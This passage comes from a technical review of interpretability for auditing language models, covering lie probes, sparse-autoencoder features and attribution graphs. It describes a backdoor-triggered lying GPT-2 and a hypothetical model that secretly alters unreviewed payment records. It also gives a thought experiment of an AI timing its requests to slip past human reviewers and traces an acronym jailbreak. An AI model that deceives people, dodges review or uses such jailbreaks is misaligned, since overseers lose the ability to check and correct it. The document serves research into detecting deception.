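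Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, because without steering the model may not have been attempting the task at all. The intermediate layers then often favoured the right answer in Mistral models, but in Llama and Gemma models they barely changed on the unreadable tasks, even though steering still produced correct answers. The directions worked best when he added them in early layers (2 to 8), while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. Even directions that steered with more than 90% accuracy favoured an incoherent set of words when he read them directly. Nadaf suggests that the directions encode an operation to perform rather than an answer.

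If a model contained a direction for the operation "say the opposite of what is true", the words associated with it might be equally incoherent, and a labeller would learn little from them. But Nadaf tested only ordinary language tasks, and he did not examine activating texts, which are the source of most labels. His results make an unreadable direction for lying plausible, but they are not evidence that one exists.

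### Whether lies share a signature

If the trouble lies in searching for named features, a general signature of lying might avoid it. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, claims to have found one that needs no labels. His measure is called residual rank. Take the activations at one layer as a table with a row for each token, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be its singular values, which show how much of the table lies along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. Then

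residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

A high value means eight directions are not enough to summarise the activations. Nyoma's idea is that when a model outputs a falsehood while representing the truth internally, its activations have more competing structure than when it is simply wrong.

To test this, he trained GPT-2 to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and to answer wrongly when it did. He trained a second copy only on the wrong answers. In the smaller GPT-2, residual rank averaged 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the copy trained only on wrong answers, and 0.076 for honest answers.

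Prompt length may explain much of this. As Nyoma describes the conditions, only the lying prompts contain the trigger, so they are longer. A table with eight rows has at most eight singular values, so its residual rank is 0. If all the singular values were equal, lengthening a prompt from 10 tokens to 12 would raise the residual rank from 0.20 to 0.33 without any lying. Real singular values are not equal, so the effect would be smaller. Still, honest and mistaken answers have nearly identical values, as one would expect if the residual rank depended on prompt length rather than conflict.

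Nyoma did control for length in a later experiment, in which a role-play instruction made Qwen2.5-1.5B lie. He padded the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" until they were as long as the lying ones. The residual rank of honest prompts rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies, and the lie scored higher for all 20 facts. But the padding lacked the varied wording of the role-play instruction, and repeated tokens probably produce similar rows, which add few new directions.

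The strongest experiment used a bluffing game in which the models had to invent their own lies. Nyoma compared each lie with a truthful answer about the same fact, using prompts of nearly equal length. The lie had the higher residual rank for all 24 facts that Qwen2.5-7B lied about and all 11 that Phi-3-mini lied about, and telling the models to hide their deception did not make it harder to detect. However, the prompts differed in whether they asked the model to mislead someone, so the higher rank could reflect the request rather than the lie. Comparing the facts a model lied about with those it answered truthfully under the same bluffing instruction would help to separate these explanations.

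Nyoma also trained probes on lies directly. A probe trained on one family of models detected lies in other families with an average AUROC of 0.93, which fell to 0.82 when the lies were also elicited in a different way. Adding the probe's direction to an honest run produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a lying run never made the model truthful. So even if the signature proves reliable, it would be better suited to monitoring a model than to correcting it.

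Moustafa and colleagues found much less agreement between kinds of lie. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on the four kinds of lie described earlier. For Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a simple linear probe had these AUROCs at two depths:

| Kind of lie | 20% of the way through the model | 66% of the way |
|---|---|---|
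| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about hazardous subjects | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe scored an honest response as more deceptive than a lie about 87% of the time. Probes trained on those same denials reached about 0.95, so the information was available. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of hazardous knowledge. But a probe that partly responds to harmful content would also get the order backwards, because the honest responses in that test admit to knowing something dangerous, while the lies resemble refusals. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the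 training and test data probably contributes to the reversal.

The best kind of lie to train on also varied with the test. At the deeper layer, fabrications were the best training examples for detecting false claims about the model itself, and omissions were best for both kinds of lie about hazardous subjects. For the gender secret, training without DolusChat worked best. Training on all three kinds together was never the best choice. The researchers did not run significance tests, so small differences may be noise, but the reversal is large, and they note that the original *Liars' Bench* study found the same thing in another model. An auditor who validates a deception feature on invented facts would need to test it again on concealed knowledge before treating an inactive feature as evidence that the model is concealing nothing.

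## Harmful computation built from harmless-looking features

A model can take a harmful step when two harmless features are on together, even if neither has any effect alone. Charbel-Raphaël's comparison of features to atoms suggests this, and an example with two features is enough to show how it works.

### A harmful step that needs two features

Suppose a company uses a language model to process its documents. One layer has a feature a, labelled "this is a payment record", and a feature b, labelled "no reviewer is listed". Each is either on (1) or off (0). A later layer computes

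g = ReLU(a + b − 1)

and whenever g is above 0, the model alters the amount before it saves the record. Both labels are accurate, and a model that handles office documents could easily need both features for honest work.

| Document | a | b | a + b − 1 | g | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday rota with a reviewer | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Saves it unchanged |
| Payment record with a reviewer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Saves it unchanged |
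| Holiday rota without a reviewer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Saves it unchanged |
| Payment record without a reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Alters the amount |

Starting from the rota with a reviewer, turning on a alone leaves g at 0, and so does turning on b alone. An auditor who added up these two effects would predict that turning on both does nothing, but g rises to 1. The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction term:

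g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

If the effects of the two features simply added up, this term would be 0.

Ablation finds both features if the auditor runs it on a payment record without a reviewer, because removing either one changes g from 1 to 0. But an auditor who had such a record could also have compared the saved amount with the original. On the other three documents, ablation changes nothing.

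Steering one feature at its normal strength reveals nothing unless the other is already on. With a at five times its normal strength and b off, g is ReLU(5 + 0 − 1) = 4, so the model alters amounts even when a reviewer is listed. The auditor would learn that something is wrong, but might blame the payment feature or dismiss the result as damage from excessive steering. If the later layer multiplied the features instead, so that g = a · b, g would stay at 0 whenever b is 0, and the auditor would see no effect however strongly they steered a.

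### Whether the combination would have its own feature

A defender of inventories could object that the model also computes g. If a later layer writes g into the activations, a sparse autoencoder trained on those activations might learn a feature that activates only on payment records without a reviewer.

Models form features for combinations of concepts. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, how to make a bomb, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous requests, which lead to a refusal. An inventory that covered the right layers could list the features involved in each step.

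The Sonnet inventory could still miss g because it covers only one layer, and the model might compute g after that layer. The model might also use g to change its output without first storing g as a direction that an autoencoder could find.

Rarity is another problem, because a combination is usually rarer than its parts. Suppose a and b are independent and each is on for one token in 10,000. Both are then on for one token in 100 million. The largest Sonnet dictionary tended to miss concepts rarer than about one in twelve million, so it could contain a and b but not the combination g. The training text matters too. Dictionaries trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had very few features for refusal when they used only pretraining text, the general text that a model learns from before developers train it as an assistant.

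Even if the dictionary includes g, its label may not help. The texts that activate g most are payment records without reviewers, so a labeller would probably write "unreviewed payment records". An auditor could learn from that label when g is active, but not that g makes the model alter the amount.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that ordinary autoencoders handle combinations badly because they rebuild an activation by adding features. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary dictionary can give the company its own feature, which hides any connection to "star" and "coffee". Otherwise it has to use the "star" and "coffee" features separately, and then it cannot distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of features. With zᵢ as the strength of feature i, its reconstruction is

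x̂ = b + Σ zᵢAᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼBᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖΓᵢⱼₖ

where A, B and Γ hold the directions for single features, pairs and triples, and the λs set how much the pairs and triples contribute. In four models of up to about 2 billion parameters, single PolySAE features were better than ordinary ones at identifying things such as a text's topic or language, by about 8 percentage points on average.

The extra terms did not make the reconstructions more accurate, though, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary dictionaries lose combinations altogether. Koromilas and colleagues also tested steering. Adding the directions for "canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 name the Keystone pipeline, while the corresponding directions from an ordinary autoencoder made it name a different pipeline. But they added only the two single-feature directions, not the pair's own, so the result doesn't directly test the interaction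 terms. Those terms describe how features combine within one layer's activations, whereas g depends on what a later layer does with them.

### A dangerous word spelled from harmless parts

Researchers traced which features influenced which others in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a harmful output with harmless-looking parts. The user had hidden the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, then asked the model to put the initials together and explain how to make the result. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to answer, then refused in its next sentence.

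The trace suggests that the model had not worked out the word before writing it. Features for the individual words combined with features for taking initials, and the results favoured outputs containing particular letters. Each letter separately made "BOMB" more likely, and the model never combined them into a representation of the whole word. The features for the last letter did not favour the right answer. Consistent with this, over repeated attempts the model nearly always got the first three letters right but misspelled the word about 10% of the time. An auditor who read the active features just before the word appeared would have seen what looked like a harmless spelling task.

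The spelling did not need an interaction like the one in g, because the letter features all pushed towards the same output and their effects could add up. A missing interaction may explain why the model then began to answer. Once it had written the word, features for bombs and for a how-to request were active, but the features for harmful requests were not active enough to produce a refusal. The two most plausible candidates for these features reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on the direct question.

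The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request for instructions. To test this, they turned on a feature for making a bomb just after the model had written the word "bomb". The features for harmful requests then activated, and the model could refuse at once. Turning up features for bombs in general, at a range of strengths, never raised the chance of an immediate refusal above 6%. In this case, an immediate refusal seems to have depended on connecting the bomb with the request, which the model did too late.

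This evidence comes from one prompt, and the successful intervention set the feature to ten times the strength it reached later in the same answer. The tracing method also doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on, and the connection seems to have failed at that step. The case does show that the features for a topic and for a request can both be active while the feature that would make the model refuse is inactive.

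### How closely effects add up in practice

If the effects of features nearly always added up, auditors could mostly ignore interactions. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far this holds. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed a random selection of them, and recorded how strongly the model favoured a chosen answer. After repeating this with many selections, they fitted a formula that gives each feature a fixed effect and adds the effects up. Their first-order SAE Additivity Residual, SAR₁, is

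SAR₁ = variance that the best additive formula leaves unexplained / total variance

A value of 0 means that the effects add up perfectly. When each feature has an even chance of removal, the contribution of pairs to SAR₁ is

Σ (average interaction term)² / 16V

where V is the total variance and the interaction term is the one calculated above for a and b. In the payment example, g is 1 in one case out of four, so V is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. The interaction term is 1, which makes SAR₁ equal to (1/16) / (3/16), or one third.

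The values in real models were much lower. Ma and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the median SAR₁ ranged from about 0.015 to 0.08. Adding up single effects therefore explained more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt.

The researchers also checked whether this was a property of the features or just of the model. They rotated the features' directions to get new ones that covered the same part of the activation and had the same total, but no longer matched the autoencoder's features. The original features had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 comparisons. The gap was wide for verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) and negligible for comparing numbers in the same model (0.065 against 0.066). This is good news for feature-based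 audits, because features are better units than arbitrary directions for predicting joint effects from separate ones.

Adding a term for every pair of features to the formula made it rank new combinations of features more accurately in all 18 settings. The average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Adding the same number of randomly chosen triples helped less.

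Single-feature effects predicted the combined effects of steering much less accurately. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama 3.1 8B, from different layers, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations of them. The additive formula left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of features reduced this to 39%. An auditor who steered these features one at a time would have had only a rough idea of their combined effect.

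Interactions also tended to be stronger in earlier layers. SAR₁ fell from the earliest to the latest layer tested in eight of nine comparisons, including from 0.27 to 0.06 for recalling facts in Mistral. The rotated directions showed much the same trend, so it probably arises partly because the model does more computation after an early layer. Smaller changes were also more additive. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings.

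A low SAR₁ doesn't rule out a hidden switch like g, because the measure is an average. Suppose a and b are among 16 active features, and each of the other 14 adds 1 to the measured output when it is on. The total variance is 14 × ¼ + 3/16, or about 3.69, and SAR₁ is 0.0625 / 3.69, or about 0.017. That is close to the lowest value in the study, yet the model still alters every payment record without a reviewer. The experiments also used ordinary language tasks and features that were already active together, so they don't show how often dangerous interactions occur.

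### Features that disappear when concepts combine

The payment example assumes that feature a stays on when feature b turns on. Real features are less stable. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that adding adjectives to a noun can switch off features that were active on the noun alone, even though the phrase still describes the same kind of object, as "yellow shovel" still describes a shovel. They built 200 series of phrases, each adding up to five compatible adjectives to a noun, and counted how many of the noun's original features had switched off.

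Typically 20–60% of them had, and the share grew as the researchers added adjectives. The main results come from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, and the pattern was broadly similar in models with up to 27 billion. Sparse autoencoders don't inevitably produce this pattern. When the researchers generated artificial activations from known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders responded to a combination with roughly the union of the features for its parts.

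Bolik and colleagues tested several explanations for the lost features. Some had already been used at earlier layers. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at a previous layer. Of these, around 80% were close to their activation threshold on the noun, so most had faded out instead of being strongly suppressed. Interference between overlapping directions seemed too weak to explain the whole effect. Autoencoders designed to reduce the replacement of general features by specific ones, such as "yellow shovel", lost features at similar rates, which is evidence against that explanation.

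The count treats a feature as either on or off, so one that drops from just above its threshold to just below counts as lost. The figures may therefore overstate how much the model's representation changes. It is also unclear whether the instability comes from the model or the autoencoder. In either case, an auditor can't assume that the features active for payment records and those active for documents without reviewers together describe a payment record without a reviewer.

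### Deception without a deceptive thought

A similar argument in AI alignment is that an AI's reasoning can be deceptive even if no single thought is, because the AI can combine good general problem-solving skills in ways that deceive people.

In one thought experiment, an AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, so an internal mechanism stops any thought about evading the staff. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because the staff are reviewing the instructions, but whenever the AI starts to consider how to avoid the review, the mechanism stops the thought.

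A monitoring process inside the AI detects only that some useful work keeps stalling. It tries a general technique that has worked before, translating the problem into an abstract network and searching for a solution there. Some of the numbers in this network represent how carefully each member of staff checks instructions. The resulting plan is to send about a dozen short requests first and wait for a particular weekday to send the long one. The plan gets past the reviewers, and the AI's mechanism for detecting deception doesn't flag it because it has never had to handle problems in this form.

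Each skill in the story is useful for honest work. Training the AI not to notice delays, resolve blockages or solve abstract versions of problems would make it much less capable. On this argument, developers would have to ensure that deception really doesn't help the AI achieve its goals, or understand the interactions between its skills well enough to notice when they start to produce deception.

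The story is deliberately fanciful, and it has drawn reasonable objections. One is that the AI strongly wants to finish its experiments but has no comparable desire to be honest. An AI with both desires might use its ingenuity to notice and avoid plans that would mislead people. Another is that the mechanism could also penalise attempts to get around it, although it would still have to detect them. An early reader asked why the AI would choose such an elaborate workaround when simpler ones might be available.

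The thought experiment is not evidence that current models behave this way. But as in the payment example, the harmful step depends on information about whether anyone will check the work. Features for reviewers, logs or inspections may therefore be good places for an auditor to start looking for harmful combinations, although they also have innocent uses.

### Dispositions that no component represents

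In the payment example, g is a number that someone could find, but critics of feature inventories argue that some dispositions may not correspond to any such number. They dispute the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a model represents everything it works with as directions in its activations. People who build inventories usually also assume that a person can understand each direction on its own. If both were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions, but it does not follow that such a list would be complete.

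The meaning of a feature can depend on how the model uses it. A computer program may keep a counter of how many times it has repeated a step. The counter affects what the program does, but it may not correspond to anything in the input or output. If a language model had a similar feature, a labeller who saw only the texts that activate it would have trouble recognising it.

A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger dictionary could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". It would describe the activations well but hide that the model represents colour and shape separately. Likewise, the dictionary might contain a feature for payment records without reviewers because the autoencoder combined a and b, even if the model doesn't compute g.

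The deeper objection is that a system can have a disposition that none of its parts represents. A bacterium behaves much as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but this behavior comes from many separate responses to its surroundings, none of which represents that goal. A chess program may prefer one move to another because of a search hundreds of moves deep. It stores the move it chose but may not store the reason anywhere, because the reason lies in the search as a whole.

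A language model could mislead customers in a similar way. It might tend to leave out a product's drawbacks when a customer seems pleased, and to round figures in the seller's favour. Both habits could involve features with accurate, harmless labels, and the model would not need a feature for misleading customers.

This argument shows that such computation is possible, but not that it is common. Its clearest examples are organisms and game-playing programs, and even its proponents would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. Habits that operate all the time should also show up in ordinary testing. For example, someone who compared the model's figures with the correct ones would soon notice that the errors favoured the seller. A habit that appears only in rare situations would be much harder to detect.

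How much the objection matters also depends on what the inventory is for. An auditor looking for examples of worrying behaviour can learn a lot from features even if some dispositions have no corresponding feature, but enumerative safety works only if every dangerous disposition has one. In the discussion of *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, a participant argues that even if many properties have a single counterpart inside the network, there is no reason to expect that every safety-relevant property does.

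### The number of combinations

An auditor could try to extend the inventory to pairs of features. A list of N features has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the 34 million features in the largest Sonnet dictionary form about 5.8 × 10¹⁴. Checking them all at a million pairs per second would take about 18 years. Leaving out dead features, about twelve million features and 7.2 × 10¹³ pairs remain, and checking those would still take more than two years. There are far more sets of three, and a harmful step might need more than three features.

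Two features can interact only if they are active in the same text and some later part of the model responds to both, so most pairs may not matter. On a single token, that leaves only the tens of thousands of pairs counted earlier. But a model can also combine information from different tokens. At 300 active features per token, a 1,000-token document has 300,000 feature activations, which form about 45 billion pairs.

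Some evidence suggests that few pairs interact. Koromilas and colleagues examined about 50 million pairs in GPT-2 and found non-negligible interaction weights for 292,361 of them, or 0.6%. If the same share held for the live Sonnet features, about 400 billion pairs would remain. This extrapolation is very rough because Sonnet is much larger than GPT-2 and because the weights describe how features combine within an activation, not what later layers do with them.

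It may also be hard to guess which pairs of features to check. In the same study, how strongly two features interacted was almost unrelated to how often they were active together (correlation 0.06). Feature labels were also of limited help. A language model rated how well 70,000 of the interactions matched the combined meaning of their two features, and only 12% scored above 0.9.

Limiting the search to features that are active together is also a problem because the auditor can observe which features those are only on the available texts. If every payment record in the test set lists a reviewer, features a and b are never active together, and the search skips the one pair that matters. Limiting the search this way works better for monitoring a model in use, where a monitor needs to consider only the features active on the current document.

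Tracing connections is a more promising way to narrow the search. An auditor could start from a harmful action, such as altering an amount, and work backwards to what drives it. In the example, this leads to g and then to a and b, without having to list all possible pairs. Tracing connections on individual prompts works only if at least one prompt turns on both features. Reading the connections from the model's weights would avoid this requirement, but the auditor would have to work out which connections matter in actual use.

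## Checking circuits instead of features

Attribution graphs apply this kind of tracing to large language models, working back from an output to its causes. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which features influenced which others in producing the output.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic researchers developed on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activations at each token separately. Because an MLP's neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the MLP's output from its input using sparse features.

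In their version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If aₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} aₖ, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where W_{k→ℓ} holds the directions that the features at layer k write into layer ℓ. Substituting these predictions for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which computes with features instead of neurons. It is an imperfect copy. The largest one for the 18-layer model had ten million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was very confident, which would have been easier to match.

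To study one prompt, they correct the copy by adding an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the difference between the real output and the prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, and each feature's effect on the input to another feature is linear.

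The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A_{s→t} = aₛ · w_{s→t}

where aₛ is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection. The edges leading into a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths and drop the nodes with the least influence. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

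The result is still a hypothesis about the original model, because the corrected copy could reach the same output by a different mechanism. The researchers test it by changing features in the original and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku had one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When they reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, so the answer was about the right size but had the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91. This counts against one possible explanation of the 8, that the model added 9 to itself, because the same process would then have added 6 to itself and given 92. The experiment supports the two separate paths but not every detail of how they work.

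### A deception feature on one prompt

With a graph, an auditor can test on a single prompt the claim that Elhage and colleagues hoped to make, that no deception feature takes part in a given circuit. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot has a recall notice in its instructions. A customer asks whether the car has any known faults, and the chatbot's answer begins with "No". The auditor traces the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes" and finds four edges:

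| Source | Target | Activation × connection | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing a known fact | Reassuring the customer | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| Customer sounds worried | Reassuring the customer | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Reassuring the customer | "No" over "Yes" | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Car has been recalled | "No" over "Yes" | 2 × (−0.5) | −1 |

The concealment feature has no direct edge to the answer, but it supplies most of the input to the reassurance feature. Together, the last two edges give "No" a lead of 1. Without the concealment feature, the reassurance feature would fall from 4 to 1, and its edge to the answer would fall from 2 to 0.5. The total would then be −0.5, which favours "Yes". If the auditor removes the concealment feature from the original model and the answer changes as predicted, the claim is false for this prompt.

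Ablation alone would have shown that the answer depends on the concealment feature. The graph also shows how the feature affects the answer. If the concealment feature had instead driven a feature for correcting false impressions, the answer would still depend on it, but the model would be using it to be honest.

Now suppose the concealment feature is just as active, but its only strong edge leads to a feature for news about consumer fraud, which has no path to the answer. This graph supports the claim, but the claim could still be wrong. Pruning may have removed weak paths that together have a large effect on the answer. Another feature may carry the same concept, so the auditor should remove all the deception features together. An error term, which has no label, may also supply much of the answer.

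The frozen attention patterns are the most serious gap. A deception feature could work by making the model attend less to the recall notice. The graph has no edge for this kind of influence. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention frozen during their interventions, so their test would miss it too. An auditor would have to repeat the removal with attention free to change.

### Wired circuits and lists of important features

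Some researchers use "circuit" for a set of features with no connections between them. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) looks for a "safety circuit" in three small models to protect it while the models train on problems they generate themselves. Without protection, the models' refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 training steps.

Their safety circuit contains every feature i for which

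average over harmful prompts of aᵢ · ∂ log P(refusal) / ∂aᵢ ≥ γ

The quantity being averaged is the feature's attribution to refusal, and γ is a threshold above 0. Fewer than 2% of features qualify. The definition records which features matter to refusal but not how they affect one another, and two models with different wiring can have the same set. Suppose each has a feature for harm and a feature for dangerous requests, both at strength 1:

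| | Chain | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from harm to dangerous request | 1 | 0 |
| Edge from harm to refusal | 0 | 2 |
| Edge from dangerous request to refusal | 2 | 2 |
| Constant in the refusal score | 0 | −2 |
| Refusal score | 2 | 2 |
| Total attribution of each feature to the score | 2 | 2 |
| Score without harm, if dangerous request stays on | 2 | 0 |

In the chain, the harm feature affects refusal only by turning on the dangerous-request feature, so the harm feature is unnecessary once the dangerous-request feature is on. In the parallel model, something else turns on the dangerous-request feature, and refusal requires both features. The definition gives the same two-feature "circuit" for both models.

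The set may be good enough for Liu and colleagues' purposes. They report that intervening on it affects refusals of harmful requests that they did not use to find it, and that keeping its activations close to their original values during training preserves refusals better than rewarding safe answers does. An auditor should be more careful with it, because averaging can hide specialised safeguards. A feature with an attribution of 5 on one harmful prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest averages only 0.05. Liu and colleagues also keep only features that they find with each of three collections of prompts, which helps to exclude features tied to particular wording but could also remove specialised safeguards. Because γ is above 0, the set leaves out features that suppress refusal, which would be important for explaining a jailbreak.

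### Prompts on which the graphs fail

Graphs often fail to give a useful explanation. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight, and recommends the method for exploration rather than for analysing prompts in bulk. An auditor with a hundred suspicious conversations might get satisfying graphs for about twenty-five, and suspicious conversations could well be harder to explain than average.

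Ameisen and colleagues publish several of their failures. In one, Haiku is asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, and correctly answers "B". The graph attributes the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark the correct option and showed through interventions that these were crucial, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

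One proposal is to explain attention by assigning it to pairs of features, one at the token receiving information and one at the token supplying it. With about a hundred active features at each token, there are about 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens, before counting the many attention heads, each of which computes its own attention pattern.

The method also failed when Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder probably performs poorly on such unusual text. This weakness matters because people who try to get around a model's safety training often write unusual text.

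Graphs also show only active features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model recognises a name but knows too little about the person, it may invent an answer because the "unable to answer" features are off, and the graph will omit them for the same reason. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

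Even a successful graph takes a lot of interpretation. After pruning, it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In one example with an invented acronym, the share of the computation accounted for, by the researchers' completeness score, fell steadily as they pruned:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

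The researchers then group similar features by hand, because a single concept is usually spread over several. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. When they test a group, they usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass. One feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. That correlation is high enough for choosing experiments but too low for ruling out a weak path. Predictions also became much worse many layers after an intervention.

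Labels also remain a problem. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled several arithmetic features. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a 6 being added to a 9. They corrected the label only because they could check every two-digit addition. Auditors can't check the label of a deception feature this way, because nobody can list every possible lie.

### From one prompt to many

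An attribution graph covers one prompt, whereas an auditor wants to know what a model does in general. The replacement model has some connection strengths that are the same for every prompt, so in principle an auditor could read them directly. In practice, millions of features share the same activations, and many pairs have strong connections that never matter because the two features are never on together. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by adjusting the connection V from feature i to feature j:

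adjusted connection = V · (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

The adjustment makes the connections much easier to interpret, but it has the same weakness as a search limited to features that are active together. If two features were never active together in the sample, the average of aᵢaⱼ is 0, so the adjusted connection is also 0, however large V is. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the adjustment handles suppression badly, for a similar reason.

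Later work has made the graphs easier to build and useful for more questions. With *Open source circuit tracing*, Anthropic released a library for producing them on open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations. An auditor could use the probe-based graphs of Palit and colleagues to study how a model came to represent that a statement was false.

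Palit and colleagues also found that the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy at a given layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Where the probe was more accurate, the graphs were more concentrated, with fewer nodes carrying most of the influence. But the researchers tested this prediction only on new combinations of concept and layer, not on entirely new concepts, so it might not carry over to deception. They also built their graphs the same way as before, so the problem with attention remains.

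### Conditions under which a lying circuit may run

A model that writes fiction needs a circuit for writing lies. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a swindler sells a recalled car, deception features ought to help produce the swindler's lines. The claim that no deception feature takes part in writing assertions would then be false of any model that writes good dialogue. A more useful claim includes a condition:

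- For every prompt on which the model speaks for itself, no deception feature helps it to assert something that it represents as false.

To check this, an auditor has to find out what turns the circuit on. Suppose the later layers compute

lie = ReLU(d + s − 1)

where d is 1 if the model represents a statement as false and s is 1 if a feature for fiction is on. On the swindler's lines, both are 1 and the circuit runs. On a real customer's question, s should be 0 and the circuit should stay off.

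A graph for the customer's question wouldn't show this arrangement, because the graph leaves out inactive features. The comparison that exposed the suppressed features for unknown names would work better. The auditor could ask the same question about the car in a story and in a real conversation, then compare the two graphs. If s explains the difference, the next step is to look for real conversations in which s activates anyway. This might happen if a customer writes in the style of a story, or if a company's instructions give the chatbot a name and a personality. The circuit would be the same in a story and in a real conversation, so this part of the audit depends on the feature that switches it on.

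To apply the condition, the auditor also has to decide which cases count before deciding whether the circuit runs in the wrong ones, and that can't be read off a graph. In the bluffing game that DeLeeuw and colleagues used, for example, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model was playing a character or lying to other players.

### Whether circuits only restate the problem

In his original post, Charbel-Raphaël dismissed the move from features to circuits as "'enumerative safety' stated in terms of circuits rather than features". He was unimpressed by the circuits researchers had found by then. The best-known one explains why GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word in one kind of sentence, but not why those two names are the candidates. In another study, the account of a two-layer model still recovered only 86% of the model's performance after four revisions.

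In his later review, he saw little progress in reverse engineering and doubted that a fixed graph of features could capture a whole model. He wrote it before the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cover more varied behaviour in a much larger model. But the explanations from those graphs are still partial, and the researchers chose which ones to present.

Circuits address only one of the two problems in his objection. He argued that a feature is neither dangerous nor safe in itself, and circuits help here because they show whether a model uses a harm feature to refuse or to comply. They don't help with completeness. An auditor would need to find every circuit that could produce a lie before saying that a model will never lie, and there are far more possible circuits than features. In the comments on his post, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a good enough explanation of a trillion-parameter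 model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

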